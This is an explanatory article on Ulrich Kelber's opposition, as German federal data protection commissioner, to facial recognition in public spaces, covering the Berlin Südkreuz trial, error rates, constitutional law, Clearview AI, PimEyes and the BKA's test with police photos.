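# Ulrich Kelber's opposition to facial recognition and biometric surveillance in public spaces

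## Kelber's office and the technology he objected to

Ulrich Kelber was Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information (BfDI, which also refers to the office) from January 2019 until the summer of 2024. In his annual report to parliament, the BfDI's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2019 zum Datenschutz* (2020), he advised Germany to do without video surveillance with facial recognition in public spaces. He did not oppose every use of the technology. In a June 2024 statement in the BfDI's *Berlin Group adopts working paper on facial recognition technology* (2024), he mentioned passport checks at airports and wanted clear limits so that people could "benefit in the end from these technologies". He saw high risks in public spaces in particular, and he rejected software meant to read emotions or character from a face.

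Kelber had been the Social Democratic (SPD) member for Bonn in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2000 when he became commissioner on 7 January 2019. Published accounts disagree about when he left. Wikipedia's *Ulrich Kelber* gives 16 May 2024 as the end of his term, but that is the day the Bundestag elected his successor, the law professor Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider. She took office on 3 September, when the Federal President appointed her (BfDI, 2024). Kelber's regular term had run out in January, more than four months before the election, according to *Data Protection* on the technology news site heise online. His own party had not wanted to support him, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner announces resignation*, and the search for a successor dragged on.

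Kelber stayed in office in the meantime. He handed his report for 2023 to the Bundestag's president on 20 March 2024 (BfDI, 2024) and was still speaking as commissioner on 5 June. *BfDI Kelber*, a farewell article that heise online published in his last days in office, put the extension at six months, which suggests that he left in early July 2024. What the office has published on facial recognition since then is not Kelber's. His successor, Specht-Riemenschneider, has since resigned, and Moritz Hennemann took over in the autumn of 2026, as Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Weder besonders hart, noch besonders lasch, sondern ausgewogen*.

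### What the commissioner could and could not do

The Federal Commissioner supervises federal bodies and providers of post and telecommunications services. The two federal bodies that matter for facial recognition are the Federal Police, which handles security at railway stations and airports, and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which runs the central police database of facial images.

Much of the commissioner's work is advice, which Kelber described in his first report, BfDI (2019), covering his predecessor's last two years. Federal ministries must involve the commissioner early when they draft a bill that touches on data protection, and Bundestag committees called the commissioner as an expert sixteen times in 2017 and 2018. The other half of the work is inspection. The commissioner's staff may enter an authority's premises and look at its files, stored data and software. If they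 find serious defects, the commissioner can lodge a formal objection (*Beanstandung*), which records the breach but does not itself stop it.

To stop it, the office needed the power to issue orders, and that power was weak in the area that concerned Kelber most. In the same report, he asked for the power to give orders to the security authorities, and for powers over the Federal Police at least equal to those the BKA's statute already gave him. A year later, the government had sent him a draft of a new Federal Police Act that would have let him issue an order only after a formal objection and contained no express power to order the deletion of data. In his report for 2019, Kelber judged that this put effective remedies at risk. He therefore had more power over the BKA's database than over the cameras of the Federal Police, which had tested live facial recognition at Berlin's Südkreuz station.

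Much of what Kelber criticised lay outside his powers. In each German state, the state police and most private companies answer to the state's own data protection authority, not the Federal Commissioner. When the Hamburg police built a face database after the riots at the 2017 G20 summit, Hamburg's commissioner ordered them to delete it. Kelber also had no jurisdiction over the American face search company Clearview AI. In such cases he could argue in public or work through joint bodies such as the Datenschutzkonferenz, the conference of the federal and state authorities. The conference's papers are collective texts, but its members do not always agree. Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg voted against the paper that explains how biometric systems work.

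### From a face to a match

That paper, the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Positionspapier zur biometrischen Analyse* (2019), breaks facial recognition into steps. A camera takes a picture, or an operator scans an existing one. Software searches the picture for face-like shapes. Once it has found one, it locates the eyes, which usually stand out from the rest of the face by their colour, and then other regions. Next it normalises the face, correcting for rotation, stretching and compression so that two pictures of the same person can be compared. It then extracts features that change little with expression, such as the upper edges of the eye sockets, the area around the cheekbones and the sides of the mouth. Finally, it turns these features into a list of numbers called the template.

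Newer systems use machine learning to find the useful features themselves, picking up patterns from large collections of training images, as Bauer, Gogoll and Zuber (2021) explain in *Gesichtserkennung*, a study for a Bavarian research institute. Like older systems, they find a face, convert it into numbers, and then compare the numbers.

The comparison produces a similarity score, which the Datenschutzkonferenz describes as a percentage. Whoever configures the system must set a threshold in advance, and the system reports a match whenever the score exceeds it.

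The meaning of a match depends on the task. In verification, the software compares one face with one stored template to check a claim, such as that a traveller is the person in the passport. Unlocking a phone works the same way. Bauer and colleagues cite Apple's figure of a one-in-a-million chance that a stranger's face unlocks an iPhone. The person being checked normally knows about the check and cooperates, and anyone a passport gate turns away can go to an officer at a desk.

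In identification, the software compares one face with many templates to find out who the person is, or whether they are on a search list. The person does not have to claim an identity or cooperate. The Datenschutzkonferenz points out that a scanner can read the veins of the palm only if the person puts a hand on it, whereas a camera can take a usable photograph of a face without the person's knowledge. Kelber advised against using identification in public spaces, and the EU's AI Act now restricts it under the name of remote biometric identification.

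Comparing a face with many others instead of one also creates more chances for error. If a comparison between two different people produces a false match with probability *p*, and the list contains *N* people, the chance that a passer-by who is not on the list matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, assuming the comparisons are independent. With the one-in-a-million figure for phones and a list of 10,000 people, that chance is about 1 percent. Real systems will have higher or lower rates, but an error rate that is negligible at a passport gate can be a serious nuisance in a station concourse.

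The remaining task, categorisation, assigns a face to a class, such as an age group, a sex or a mood, without needing to establish who the person is. According to Bauer and colleagues, a program may estimate age from wrinkles and mood from the position of the corners of the mouth. In June 2024 Kelber rejected only part of this field, the inference of emotions and character traits, citing inaccuracy and the extremely high risk of discrimination. His rejection does not rule out, for example, a system that detects when a driver is falling asleep, which Bauer and colleagues count among the useful applications.

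The evidence on discrimination is more mixed than his wording suggests, at least for the simpler categories. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Buolamwini and Gebru that Bauer and colleagues discuss, found that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex did worse on women and on people with darker skin. In a follow-up test in 2020, the gap between skin types had almost disappeared in Microsoft's and Amazon's programs, though differences in estimating age remained. These results do not vindicate emotion recognition, because it is doubtful whether faces reliably show emotions at all.

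### Why no threshold removes both errors

A system that searches for people on a list can miss someone who is on it or raise a false alarm about someone who is not. The false alarm rate is the share of people not on the list whom the system reports as a match. Reducing one error tends to increase the other because the scores of people on the list overlap with those of people who are not.

Suppose a camera catches a wanted man from the side in poor light, and his image gets a similarity score of 74 against his police photograph. A stranger who resembles him looks straight into the lens and scores 78 against the same photograph. With a threshold of 70, the system reports both men. At 76 it reports only the stranger, and at 80 it reports neither. No threshold picks out the wanted man alone. Better cameras or software can make him score higher than the stranger, but with a given system, the operator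 can only trade false matches for missed ones, or the reverse.

The right balance between false matches and missed matches depends on the purpose. The Datenschutzkonferenz uses the example of a door to a high-security area, where the operator sets a high threshold to keep intruders out and accepts that the door will sometimes stay shut for people who are entitled to enter. When police compare faces in a station with a search list, a higher threshold means that they stop fewer travellers who have done nothing but miss more wanted people.

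General accuracy figures are of limited help here. Bauer and colleagues put the best results in American government tests at 99.97 percent under ideal conditions, and calculate that an error rate of 0.03 percent still means three wrongly recognised people in 10,000. That figure doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Steady light and a frontal view are also normal at a passport gate, while surveillance images can be blurred, taken from odd angles or, during the pandemic, show people in masks.

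### Live and retrospective searches

Police can run an identification search live, comparing faces as people pass a camera, as in the Südkreuz trial, or retrospectively, on existing images. The best-documented German case of retrospective searching is in Hamburg, which Engel examines in *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector*. After the G20 riots, the Hamburg police pooled their own footage with recordings from suburban railway stations, material from the internet and private pictures. Software extracted templates from the faces it found, supposedly more than 100,000. The police then searched this collection for individual suspects on the public prosecutor's orders, and clerks checked the hits.

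A retrospective search can start from a specific crime and leaves time for a person to check each result, which makes it easier to defend than a permanent live scan. But the Hamburg collection also included the faces of people who had merely been in the area. The Hamburg Administrative Court overturned the commissioner's deletion order, accepting a broadly worded clause of the Federal Data Protection Act as a sufficient legal basis. The clause allows the processing of biometric data where this is "absolutely necessary" for the task, and the court reasoned that human reviewers would have needed far too long. Bauer and colleagues doubt that such general clauses are precise enough for so serious a measure.

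### The constitutional starting point

Their doubt rests on the right to informational self-determination, which the Federal Constitutional Court developed in its census judgment of 1983. This right in principle lets individuals decide how their personal data is disclosed and used. The state may restrict it only for an overriding public interest and on the basis of a clear statute (Federal Constitutional Court, 1983). The police and other authorities therefore need a law that allows them to process personal data, whereas private citizens may do anything the law does not forbid. Kelber relied on this rule when he cited a missing legal basis as one of his reasons against facial recognition.

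Whether a scan restricts anyone's right is less clear if the computer finds nothing and deletes the data at once. The Federal Constitutional Court settled this question for cars in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018). Bavarian police used concealed devices to read the plates of passing vehicles and check them against search lists. The system automatically deleted plates that didn't match, and an officer compared the image of any match with the database entry by eye. A driver with homes in Bavaria and Austria sued, and the Federal Administrative Court ruled that his rights were not affected because his plate was not on any list.

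The Federal Constitutional Court disagreed and departed from its own earlier decision. It held that reading a plate interferes with the right, and that checking the plate against the list is a further interference, whatever the result. The test was whether the authorities' interest in the data had become specific enough to affect the person directly. The court also held that people do not lose protection by going out in public with a plate that everyone can see. The vote on scans without a match was five to two.

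An interference can still be lawful, however. The Federal Constitutional Court considered the scans less serious because the check took seconds and left no trace for most drivers, but more serious because they caught an indefinite number of people who had given the police no reason to check them. It concluded that such searches generally need objectively defined and limited grounds and must protect interests of at least considerable weight. Parts of the Bavarian law failed that standard, but the court allowed plate scanning in principle, including random checks with a clear connection to the border.

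Facial recognition follows the same steps of capture, comparison and deletion as number plate scanning. Engel argues that it must meet an even higher standard, because a face is itself biometric data about a person, whereas a number plate can be linked to a person only through the vehicle register. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on analogy, since the Constitutional Court had not yet decided a case on facial recognition when Engel wrote. The Hamburg court had hinted that searches connected with a crime might be treated differently. Engel also thinks that permanent scanning at a single station would probably not breach the separate constitutional ban on total surveillance, because it would not track people elsewhere.

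German constitutional law therefore supports Kelber's demand for a specific statute more firmly than it supports a permanent prohibition. Bauer and colleagues believe that parliament could pass such a statute within very narrow limits. The police could scan only if there were a concrete danger to life, limb, liberty or the existence of the state, or a particularly serious crime to solve. They would need a judge's approval and the involvement of the Federal Commissioner, and could scan only for a limited time and at places where they expect to find the person they are looking for. The three researchers still advised parliament to wait until a public debate had shown whether people accept the technology.

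## The field trial at Berlin Südkreuz station and Kelber's advice against facial recognition

The Federal Police tested facial recognition without such a statute. From 1 August 2017 to 31 July 2018, they ran it on live video at Berlin Südkreuz station to see whether software could pick out people on a search list. The interior minister took the results as proof that the technology was ready for wide use, but Kelber saw them as a reason not to use it.

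### How the police ran the trial

Most of the published detail comes from the Bundesregierung's *Ergebnisse des Pilotprojekts zur biometrischen Gesichtserkennung am Bahnhof Berlin Südkreuz* (2018), the federal government's answer to written questions from the Left party. The search list contained volunteers instead of suspects, and any adult who regularly used the station could sign up. The Left party put their number at 312, but *Einsatz und Rechtsgrundlage von intelligenter Videoüberwachung*, a Bundestag question from the liberal FDP, gives 275. Each volunteer carried a transponder so that the police could check the software's matches against who had actually walked past.

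Volunteers got a 25-euro Amazon voucher for taking part, and those who passed through most often could win prizes such as an Apple watch, according to *Imminent dystopia?*, Eireiner's (2020) study of the press coverage. The volunteers had not known that the transponders could also record speed and temperature. One camera pointed at an entrance, one at an escalator and one at an exit. Blue stickers marked the test areas, and people could avoid the scan at the escalator by keeping to the side marked in white. Dell, Elbex and L-1 Identity Solutions supplied the software.

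The test cameras captured about 26,000 people on an average day, roughly a quarter of those who used the station, and almost none of them had volunteered.

For the first six months, the search list contained good photographs. For the next six, the police used several stills of each volunteer from the station's own surveillance cameras, to imitate the blurred or badly lit pictures that investigators often have. The Left party objected that the systems then only had to recognise people in images from the same cameras. The federal government replied that other stations have similar cameras, so the stills could just as well have come from there. This reply doesn't address the fact that a picture of a suspect may also come from a phone or a shop.

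### One trial, several sets of results

The police assessed the three systems separately and in combination. In "OR" mode, the combined system raises an alarm when any one of the three reports a match, and in "AND" mode only when all three do. OR mode finds more of the people on the list but produces more false alarms, much as a lower threshold does.

Citing the police report, Engel gives an average hit rate for the single systems of 68.5 percent in the first phase and 82.8 percent in the second. Their average false alarm rate was between 0.12 and 0.25 percent in the first phase and 0.07 percent in the second. The combined system had hit rates of 84.9 and 91.2 percent in the two phases, with false alarm rates of 0.67 and 0.34 percent. In its questions, the Left party gives a lower first-phase hit rate for the combined system, 76.7 percent. It also reports that in AND mode, the second-phase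 false alarm rate fell to 0.00018 percent and the hit rate to about two thirds.

The Interior Ministry published the police report on 11 October 2018. The police called the scores "excellent" and judged two of the three systems fit for practical use. According to the broadcaster DW, the ministry summarized the results as an average accuracy of 80 percent, with one person in 1,000 falsely identified. The interior minister, Horst Seehofer, announced that broad implementation was now possible.

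The Chaos Computer Club (CCC), Germany's largest association of hackers, accused the authorities of deliberately embellishing the results. According to Eireiner's account of the objection, the individual systems had managed between 12 and 65.8 percent in the first phase, and only the combination of all three did better. These figures are hard to reconcile with the official ones, since three systems cannot average 68.5 percent if the best reached 65.8. One likely explanation is that the official figure was the best system's result averaged over time, with two digits transposed. The false alarm rates also suggest that the official figures were not averages of the three systems. A combined system in OR mode cannot raise more false alarms than its three parts together. If the three averaged 0.07 percent, the combined rate could be at most 0.21 percent, but the reported rate was 0.34 percent.

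If that reading is right, the figures that circulated as averages were the results of the best product in the test, and the CCC had good reason to complain about how they were presented. This does not show that anyone meant to deceive.

Other critics objected to the test conditions. The campaign group Endstation pointed out in *Zum Abschlussbericht Südkreuz* (2018) that Südkreuz is a modern, well-lit station and that the prizes encouraged volunteers to cooperate. Nobody had tested how well the systems recognise people who partly cover their faces to avoid it. The German government saw no reason to expect different results in real operation. It said that volunteers who asked were told to behave naturally, and that spot checks had found no fundamental problem with hats and scarves, though the police had not measured their effect.

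The government also gave no breakdown of the volunteers by age, sex or skin colour, saying only that they reflected the mix of travellers at the station. The manufacturers kept their algorithms secret. The published results therefore cannot show whether false alarms affected people with darker skin more often.

### How many alarms would be right

Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, most alarms can be wrong if few of the people scanned are wanted. Suppose that 100,000 people pass the cameras and 10 of them are wanted. With a hit rate of 80 percent, the system correctly reports 8 of the 10. With a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it also wrongly reports about 100 of the other 99,990. So only 8 of about 108 alarms, or roughly 7 percent, are correct.

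More generally, if *W* of *N* passers-by are wanted, the hit rate is *h* and the false alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are right is *hW* / (*hW* + *f*(*N* − *W*)). Wanted people are so rare in a station that the result depends far more on *f* than on *h*. The same invented crowd gives very different results with the different rates from the trial:

| Rates used | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
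|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry's summary | 80% | 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |
| Combined system, OR, first phase | 84.9% | 0.67% | 8.5 | 670 | 1% |
| Combined system, OR, second phase | 91.2% | 0.34% | 9.1 | 340 | 3% |
| Combined system, AND, second phase | about 67% | 0.00018% | 6.7 | 0.2 | 97% |

The last row suggests that the 2018 software could already run with almost no false alarms if the police accepted missing one wanted person in three. This is a problem for anyone who rejects the technology because of its errors.

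However, there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. The police checked the results for about 2 million scans in the second phase, so a rate of 0.00018 percent amounts to about four false alarms, too few for a reliable estimate. The search list was also short, with only about 300 people. If it had 10,000 and the chance of error in each comparison stayed the same, the example would produce about six false alarms, and only a little over half of all alarms would be right. The police were also attracted to a different setting, the OR system. In the passage that the Left party quoted, they stressed that it could significantly raise the chance of finding a wanted person, though with more false alarms.

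The trial's counts are less favourable than its percentages. In the second phase, the three systems produced 6,760 false alarms and missed 567 volunteers in the weeks that the police checked. If each of the 6,835 transponder records that the police checked stands for one volunteer walking past, there were about 6,300 correct alarms. Around half of all alarms were therefore wrong, even though the volunteers, who had an incentive to walk past as often as possible, passed far more often than real suspects would.

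Public debate often confused the share of people who trigger a false alarm with the share of alarms that are false. In December 2017, DW reported that 0.3 percent of *matches* had proved false. That would have been an extraordinarily low rate, so the figure was probably a share of the people scanned. A similar gap appears in London. *Privacy, bias and safety* (Meyer, 2020) reports that the Metropolitan Police put false positives at 0.1 percent, while an independent evaluation found an inaccuracy rate of 81 percent. Both figures can be true if the police calculated false alarms as a share of all faces scanned and the evaluators calculated them as a share of all alarms.

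The German government stressed that the software would only alert officers, who would compare the two pictures and dismiss any error without further consequences for the traveller. This is a reasonable reply to the fear of automatic arrests, but the trial did not include this check by officers. At a false alarm rate of 0.34 percent, officers at Südkreuz would have had to dismiss nearly 90 false alarms a day from the test cameras alone. The Left party cited a police projection of 1,020 a day for an OR system with 15 cameras and an assumed 15,000 people. That is far more than 0.34 percent of 15,000, presumably because several cameras would scan the same traveller.

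### Kelber's case in his report for 2019

Kelber urged restraint on facial recognition in early 2019, soon after he became commissioner, according to a press release from his office that Engel cites. He explained his reasons more fully in section 6.2 of his activity report for 2019, the BfDI's *28. Tätigkeitsbericht zum Datenschutz* (2020).

He first raised fundamental reservations about the test's method and therefore about what its results could prove, but he did not explain them in that section. The detailed criticism came from the CCC, Endstation and the opposition. He also considered the rate of wrongly recognised people "far too high" for widespread real-world use, but did not say what rate he would have accepted.

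Kelber argued that analysing a person's biometric data and comparing it with databases interferes deeply with fundamental rights, and that no statute permitted the police to do this. He added that the constitution rightly sets very high requirements for such a statute.

Kelber's last argument was that if a law allowed the police to use facial recognition, there was a real danger that the state would gradually extend biometric surveillance of the population. Digital surveillance cameras were everywhere, he wrote, so the necessary images already existed, and experience had shown that legal limits on access to data often fall away one after another. He therefore wanted a broad public debate on whether the police should have this power at all, and refused to treat biometric video analysis as just another police tool.

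Section 6.2 ends with Kelber's formal recommendation against facial recognition in public spaces. The summary at the front of the report gives the error rate and the missing legal basis as the reasons. This is weaker than his full argument because it leaves out his concern about widening powers. Better software could fix the error rate and a new statute could provide the legal basis, but neither would address that concern.

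Kelber had more direct influence on the second part of the trial, which began on 18 June 2019. This time the software looked for situations such as a person lying on the ground, abandoned luggage, a crowd or someone entering a closed area. Actors staged some of these. According to the manufacturers, facial recognition and other biometric functions were switched off.

His office advised on this part in advance and sought modest changes. The organisers had wanted to include the whole station on test days, but Kelber persuaded them to confine the test to marked areas. He also pressed for more and better-placed signs.

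### The plan for 135 stations

DW reported in October 2019 that Seehofer wanted video surveillance in almost all major stations by 2024, with facial recognition as an important part of the campaign. Some Social Democrats in the governing coalition were sceptical.

In *Weichenstellung*, a speech to the CCC's congress on 30 December, Kelber (2019) warned that Germany was making choices about data protection that would be hard to reverse. In his report for 2019, he went well beyond facial recognition, calling for a moratorium on new security laws and a review of the security authorities' existing powers before the government asked for more.

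By then the Interior Ministry's plan covered 135 stations and 14 airports. On 6 January 2020, someone asked the ministry under the freedom of information act which ones. The ministry refused to name them in its reply of 22 January, *Gesichtserkennungssysteme an 135 deutschen Bahnhöfen und 14 Flughäfen* (2020), arguing that the list could reveal how the Federal Police planned their video surveillance. This secrecy conflicted with the public debate that Kelber wanted.

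Within days, the ministry removed facial recognition from the draft Federal Police Act. Shortly before, Kelber had said that there was no legal basis for automated facial recognition in public spaces, and that people who could not move around unobserved might stay away from demonstrations. Meyer notes the timing, but timing alone does not show that Kelber caused the change. The ministry still called the technology very useful and the trial's false positives minimal. Its stated reason was that it wanted to establish public acceptance and hold the debate before passing a law, and on that point it now agreed with Kelber.

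The ministry maintained that it needed no new law because section 27 of the Federal Police Act already allowed the automatic evaluation of camera images. That section lets the police use "automatic image capture and image recording devices" to detect dangers at places such as stations and airports. The ministry had also relied on section 27 for the trial, arguing that the comparison had no legal consequences for anyone and interfered with people's rights hardly more than ordinary video surveillance did.

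The argument is weak because recording a crowd is a different operation from measuring every face in it and comparing the results with a list. FDP members had made this point in the questions that led to another government answer, Bundesregierung (2018), and noted that the Baden-Württemberg legislature took the same view. Engel adds that section 27 does not mention facial recognition and lacks the safeguards that the Federal Constitutional Court requires for number plate scanning, including rules on transparency, supervision and the use and deletion of data. The court's number plate decision, which came weeks after the government had defended the trial, also undercut the claim that a scan without consequences hardly counts.

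### What better software would change

Kelber's objection about errors is the most dated of his objections. It concerned systems that the police tested in 2017 and 2018, and a system that did much better in a real station would need a new assessment. In the example above, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.1 percent to about 0.008 percent for half of the alarms to be correct. The AND results suggest that this was achievable even then, at least with a short list.

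If 135 stations each scanned as many people as the test cameras at Südkreuz, the police would make about 3.5 million scans a day. A false alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce about 3,500 false alarms daily, while a rate of 0.00018 percent would produce about six. Six a day is hard to call "far too high" if an officer checks each one, although the police would still have to show that the errors did not fall mainly on particular groups.

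None of this affects the legal argument, because even a perfect system would have to read the faces of all 99,990 people in the example whom nobody is looking for. Under the number plate decision, such a check interferes with their rights even when it finds nothing. Fewer errors would make the interference easier to justify, because fewer innocent people would have to identify themselves to an officer, but a statute would still have to authorise it. Better recognition could even strengthen Kelber's point about demonstrations, since people have more reason to stay away if the cameras can reliably identify them.

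The argument about widening powers does not depend on accuracy either, but it does depend on a prediction. Kelber gave no example in section 6.2, though German law contains one. DW reports that until 2017 the authorities could search passport photographs automatically only in criminal cases, and that an amendment then allowed searches without grounds for suspicion. Stations already had the cameras for a similar expansion, about 6,000 at 900 stations by Eireiner's count, so the police might need little more than new software to extend the scans. The Chaos Computer Club's *CCC calls for ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces* (2024) reports a growing number of cases in which police used biometric surveillance without a legal basis. The club is a committed opponent of the technology, but if it is right, the police sometimes extend surveillance before parliament has changed the law.

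Still, almost any police power can be expanded, so the risk of expansion is not enough reason to refuse one. Parliament can write narrow conditions into a statute, and the Constitutional Court has struck down parts of surveillance laws that went too far. The risk is a stronger argument against facial recognition than against most powers because the cameras are already in place, and police can look for more people just by adding them to the search list. The likelihood of such an expansion is a political judgement, which Kelber was entitled to make but could not prove.

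His two lasting arguments also conflict over whether parliament should legislate. A precise law would solve the problem if the problem is the missing legal basis, but passing it would be dangerous if the problem is that powers widen once they exist. The choice is now a real one, since an amendment in Bundestag paper 21/6990 would add a section on real-time biometric detection to the Federal Police Act.

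## Face search in use: Clearview AI, the BKA and Kelber's objections

The software at Südkreuz could recognise only the few hundred volunteers on its search list, whereas an online face search compares a photo of a stranger with pictures from the internet, which often lead to a name. A picture from a phone or a street camera can be enough, so these services also threaten the anonymity in public spaces that Kelber wanted to protect.

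### How an online face search works

The Berlin organisation AlgorithmWatch (2025) divides the work of a search engine into crawling, indexing and ranking. In crawling, a program collects pictures from websites. In indexing, software finds the faces in them, turns each face into a template and stores it with the address of the page. When a user uploads a photo, the software makes a template from it and ranks the stored faces by similarity. Results can appear within seconds because most of the work is done before anyone searches.

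The American company Clearview AI reportedly holds more than 30 billion facial images from news sites, social media and online videos, according to *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), a notice on the website of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities. Clearview can link a face to image tags, locations and source pages, so a search returns something close to a profile of the person. Its customers have included police forces, governments and companies.

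PimEyes, which two graduates started in Poland as a hobby project, offers a similar search to anyone. It doesn't supply names, but the pages where it finds a face often do. In 2020 the journalists Laufer and Meineck tested it on 94 members of the Bundestag for *A Polish company is abolishing our anonymity*. They took screenshots from parliamentary television, many showing the face from the side, and shrank the heads to the size of stamps. PimEyes returned more than 2,500 links in less than five minutes and found other photos of 93 of the 94 politicians.

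The test counted a politician as found if at least one photo was correct, so the result does not mean that 99 percent of the links were right. Politicians also appear online far more often than most people. But the test shows that small, badly angled pictures offer little protection to anyone whose face is already in the database.

The founders told Laufer and Meineck that users were supposed to upload only photos of themselves. Yet paying customers could set alerts for up to 25 faces, and the company offered a discount for 100 million searches a month. The company had earlier suggested on its website that users search for celebrities.

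### Why Clearview AI broke data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In May 2023 the Austrian authority found that Clearview had broken this rule by scanning a complainant's face and converting its features into numbers. It also found that the company used his pictures for a completely different purpose from the one they were published for, and that storing them permanently went beyond what the law allows.

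The Austrian authority considered whether Clearview could rely on a legitimate interest for any data that were not biometric. It held that a purely commercial interest did not outweigh the complainant's privacy. This was its response to Clearview's most obvious defence, that the photos were already public.

PimEyes's founders argued instead that their service does not identify anyone because it attaches no names to faces. This is hard to accept, since the service supplies links that lead to the name. Stefan Brink, then data protection commissioner of Baden-Württemberg, told Laufer and Meineck that the company would need the express consent of everyone in its database, which then held 900 million faces.

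### The case of Matthias Marx

The best-known German case began in January 2020, two days after the *New York Times* revealed Clearview's existence. Matthias Marx, a member of the Chaos Computer Club, sent the company a photo and asked what data it held about him. Clearview also asked for an official identity document. Marx ignored the request, but the company sent him search results anyway, according to EDRi's *How to Reclaim Your Face From Clearview AI* (2021), an account by the club and the Austrian privacy organisation noyb.

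Marx complained to Hamburg's data protection authority in February. The authority at first replied that the GDPR did not apply, but opened an investigation after he sent further arguments. In May, Clearview sent him new results, including eight pictures of other people, although it had told him it had deleted his search photo. In August, the authority ordered the company to answer 17 questions.

Clearview argued that it did not monitor anyone's behaviour and provided only a "snapshot" of pictures on the internet. This mattered because the GDPR covers a company without an establishment in the EU if it monitors the behaviour of people there. The Hamburg authority's letter to the company (HmbBfDI, 2021) pointed out that the results included an archived picture from 2012 that showed Marx as a student. Clearview was therefore recording sources over time and linking them to a person. The authority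 considered the errors in some of the results irrelevant.

It then found that the number Clearview had calculated from Marx's face, called a hash value, was biometric data because it made him identifiable. Marx had not consented and no other exception applied, so the processing was unlawful.

The remedy was much narrower than the finding. The authority asked Clearview to delete the hash value by 12 February 2021, but not the photos themselves, from which the company could presumably calculate a new value. It also did not ban Clearview from processing other people's faces. EDRi calls this a deletion order, though the letter is worded as a request backed by the power to issue an order. According to noyb's case history, the authority decided in December 2022 to take no further measures.

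Hamburg's authority decided this case, not Kelber.

Enforcement against PimEyes has gone no better. Brink opened proceedings in May 2021, warning in a press release that people could lose their anonymity. In Hamburg, a complaint from July 2020 ended after more than five years with an "information letter" to the company, according to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*. The authority considered the service illegal but saw no need for further steps because PimEyes was apparently based in Dubai and didn't answer. noyb sued the authority on 30 April 2026, according to *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (kantorkel, 2026), a report for the Chaos Computer Club. The report suggests that the authority could freeze funds in Europe or order the company's service providers to delete data.

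Austria's data protection authority has been similarly reluctant to go beyond the individual complainant. It told Clearview to erase one man's data, but in January 2025 a court ordered the authority to decide again on his request for a ban, according to noyb. European authorities have been fairly clear that these databases are illegal, but have found it difficult to stop them.

### What Kelber said about the two companies

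Kelber seems to have said little in public about either company. His most substantial statement on Clearview is in his activity report for 2020, the BfDI's *29. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*. He wrote that many security authorities around the world had already used such services, which searched photos on employers' websites as well as social networks.

When members of the European Parliament asked about Clearview, Kelber helped draft the EDPB's reply as a rapporteur. In the June 2020 letter, the EDPB (2020) accepted that police may, under strict conditions, compare faces with official databases established by law. A service like Clearview's was "fundamentally different" because the police would have to share data with a private company outside the EU, which would search an arbitrary collection of pictures. The board doubted that any European or national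 law allowed this.

The letter is a collective text, but Kelber added in his own name that he was critical of processing the data in a country such as the United States. He also strongly supported the board's call for a political debate about facial recognition.

He was much more forceful about live scanning in the same section. He compared it to the police checking everyone who enters a station, or fingerprinting everyone at the door and matching the prints against police lists. He argued that it would make everyone a suspect until the computer found no match, reversing the presumption that citizens are law-abiding.

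The fingerprint comparison is a good answer to the idea that a scan without a match is harmless. It reflects the burden on travellers less accurately, because they would have to stop and cooperate to give a fingerprint but can walk past a camera without noticing it. A face scan is therefore less of a nuisance, but also easier to extend without public resistance.

The known response to PimEyes from Kelber's office is brief. Anke Domscheit-Berg, a member of the Bundestag for the Left party, wrote to Kelber after Laufer and Meineck's investigation. His spokesperson said he would ask the Polish authority for more information.

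### The BKA's test with millions of police photos

Kelber supervised the BKA, which had commissioned the Fraunhofer Institute for Computer Graphics Research to compare four commercial facial recognition systems. The BKA supplied copies of photos from INPOL-Z, the central police information system. Each system searched about 4.8 million frontal images of some 3 million people, according to a letter from Kelber's office (BfDI, 2023). The institute delivered its evaluation in December 2019.

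Laufer and Meineck put the number of people in the police system at around 3.65 million in 2020, so the test included roughly four in five of them. Unlike the Federal Police at Südkreuz, the BKA was not testing the software on volunteers.

Marx, the complainant in the Hamburg case, asked Kelber's office about the test in April 2021. The office replied only on 27 July 2023 and apologised for an office error. A staff member signed the letter on Kelber's behalf. The office considered it "problematic" to use personal data to test IT products and stated that there was no legal basis. It explained that photos used to identify people belong to a specially protected category, so the BKA needed either a statute or the consent of the people concerned. The office had told the BKA about its objections, but did not mention an order or formal objection in the letter.

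The BKA considered the GDPR a sufficient basis, according to heise's *Real-time facial recognition*. Heise also reports that the institute used the pictures to upgrade the BKA's own recognition system, whereas Kelber's office described only a comparison of products on the market. The difference matters for the BKA's justification because choosing a product and improving a system already in use are different purposes.

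Dirk Peglow, chairman of the detectives' association BDK, responded to the criticism by saying that the police depend on modern technology and that data protection "must not become the protection of perpetrators". If the necessary powers did not exist, he said, parliament should create them as quickly as possible. That call does not really contradict Kelber, who objected that the BKA had acted before parliament gave it such a power.

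Still, Kelber's position means that parliament has to authorise any large test with police photos to measure how often the software fails, since nobody could collect consent from 3 million suspects and convicts. This is awkward because he had criticised the method of the Südkreuz trial, and a search among 3 million people is a much more realistic test for the BKA's work than a search among 300 volunteers. The harm to each person was smaller than in a real search, since the test was not meant to find anyone. But the police had taken these pictures for their own work, and the people in them had no say in whether they were used to compare products.

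### Camera systems in Saxony and Berlin

Police in Saxony have gone beyond testing. Biometric Update's *Germany's live facial recognition system could be unconstitutional* reports that they have used a system called PerIS since a 2019 pilot project against cross-border crime, and that Berlin has used it with their help. The cameras record the number plates of passing vehicles and the faces of drivers and passengers. Software can compare the faces with suspects from a particular investigation within seconds.

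This search is narrower than the one the interior minister had planned for stations, because it begins with a specific case, but the cameras still record everyone who drives past. According to heise, the German Bar Association complained that the Saxon police kept no statistics on how often the system was used or whether it worked. Berlin's prosecutors denied that this was comprehensive surveillance.

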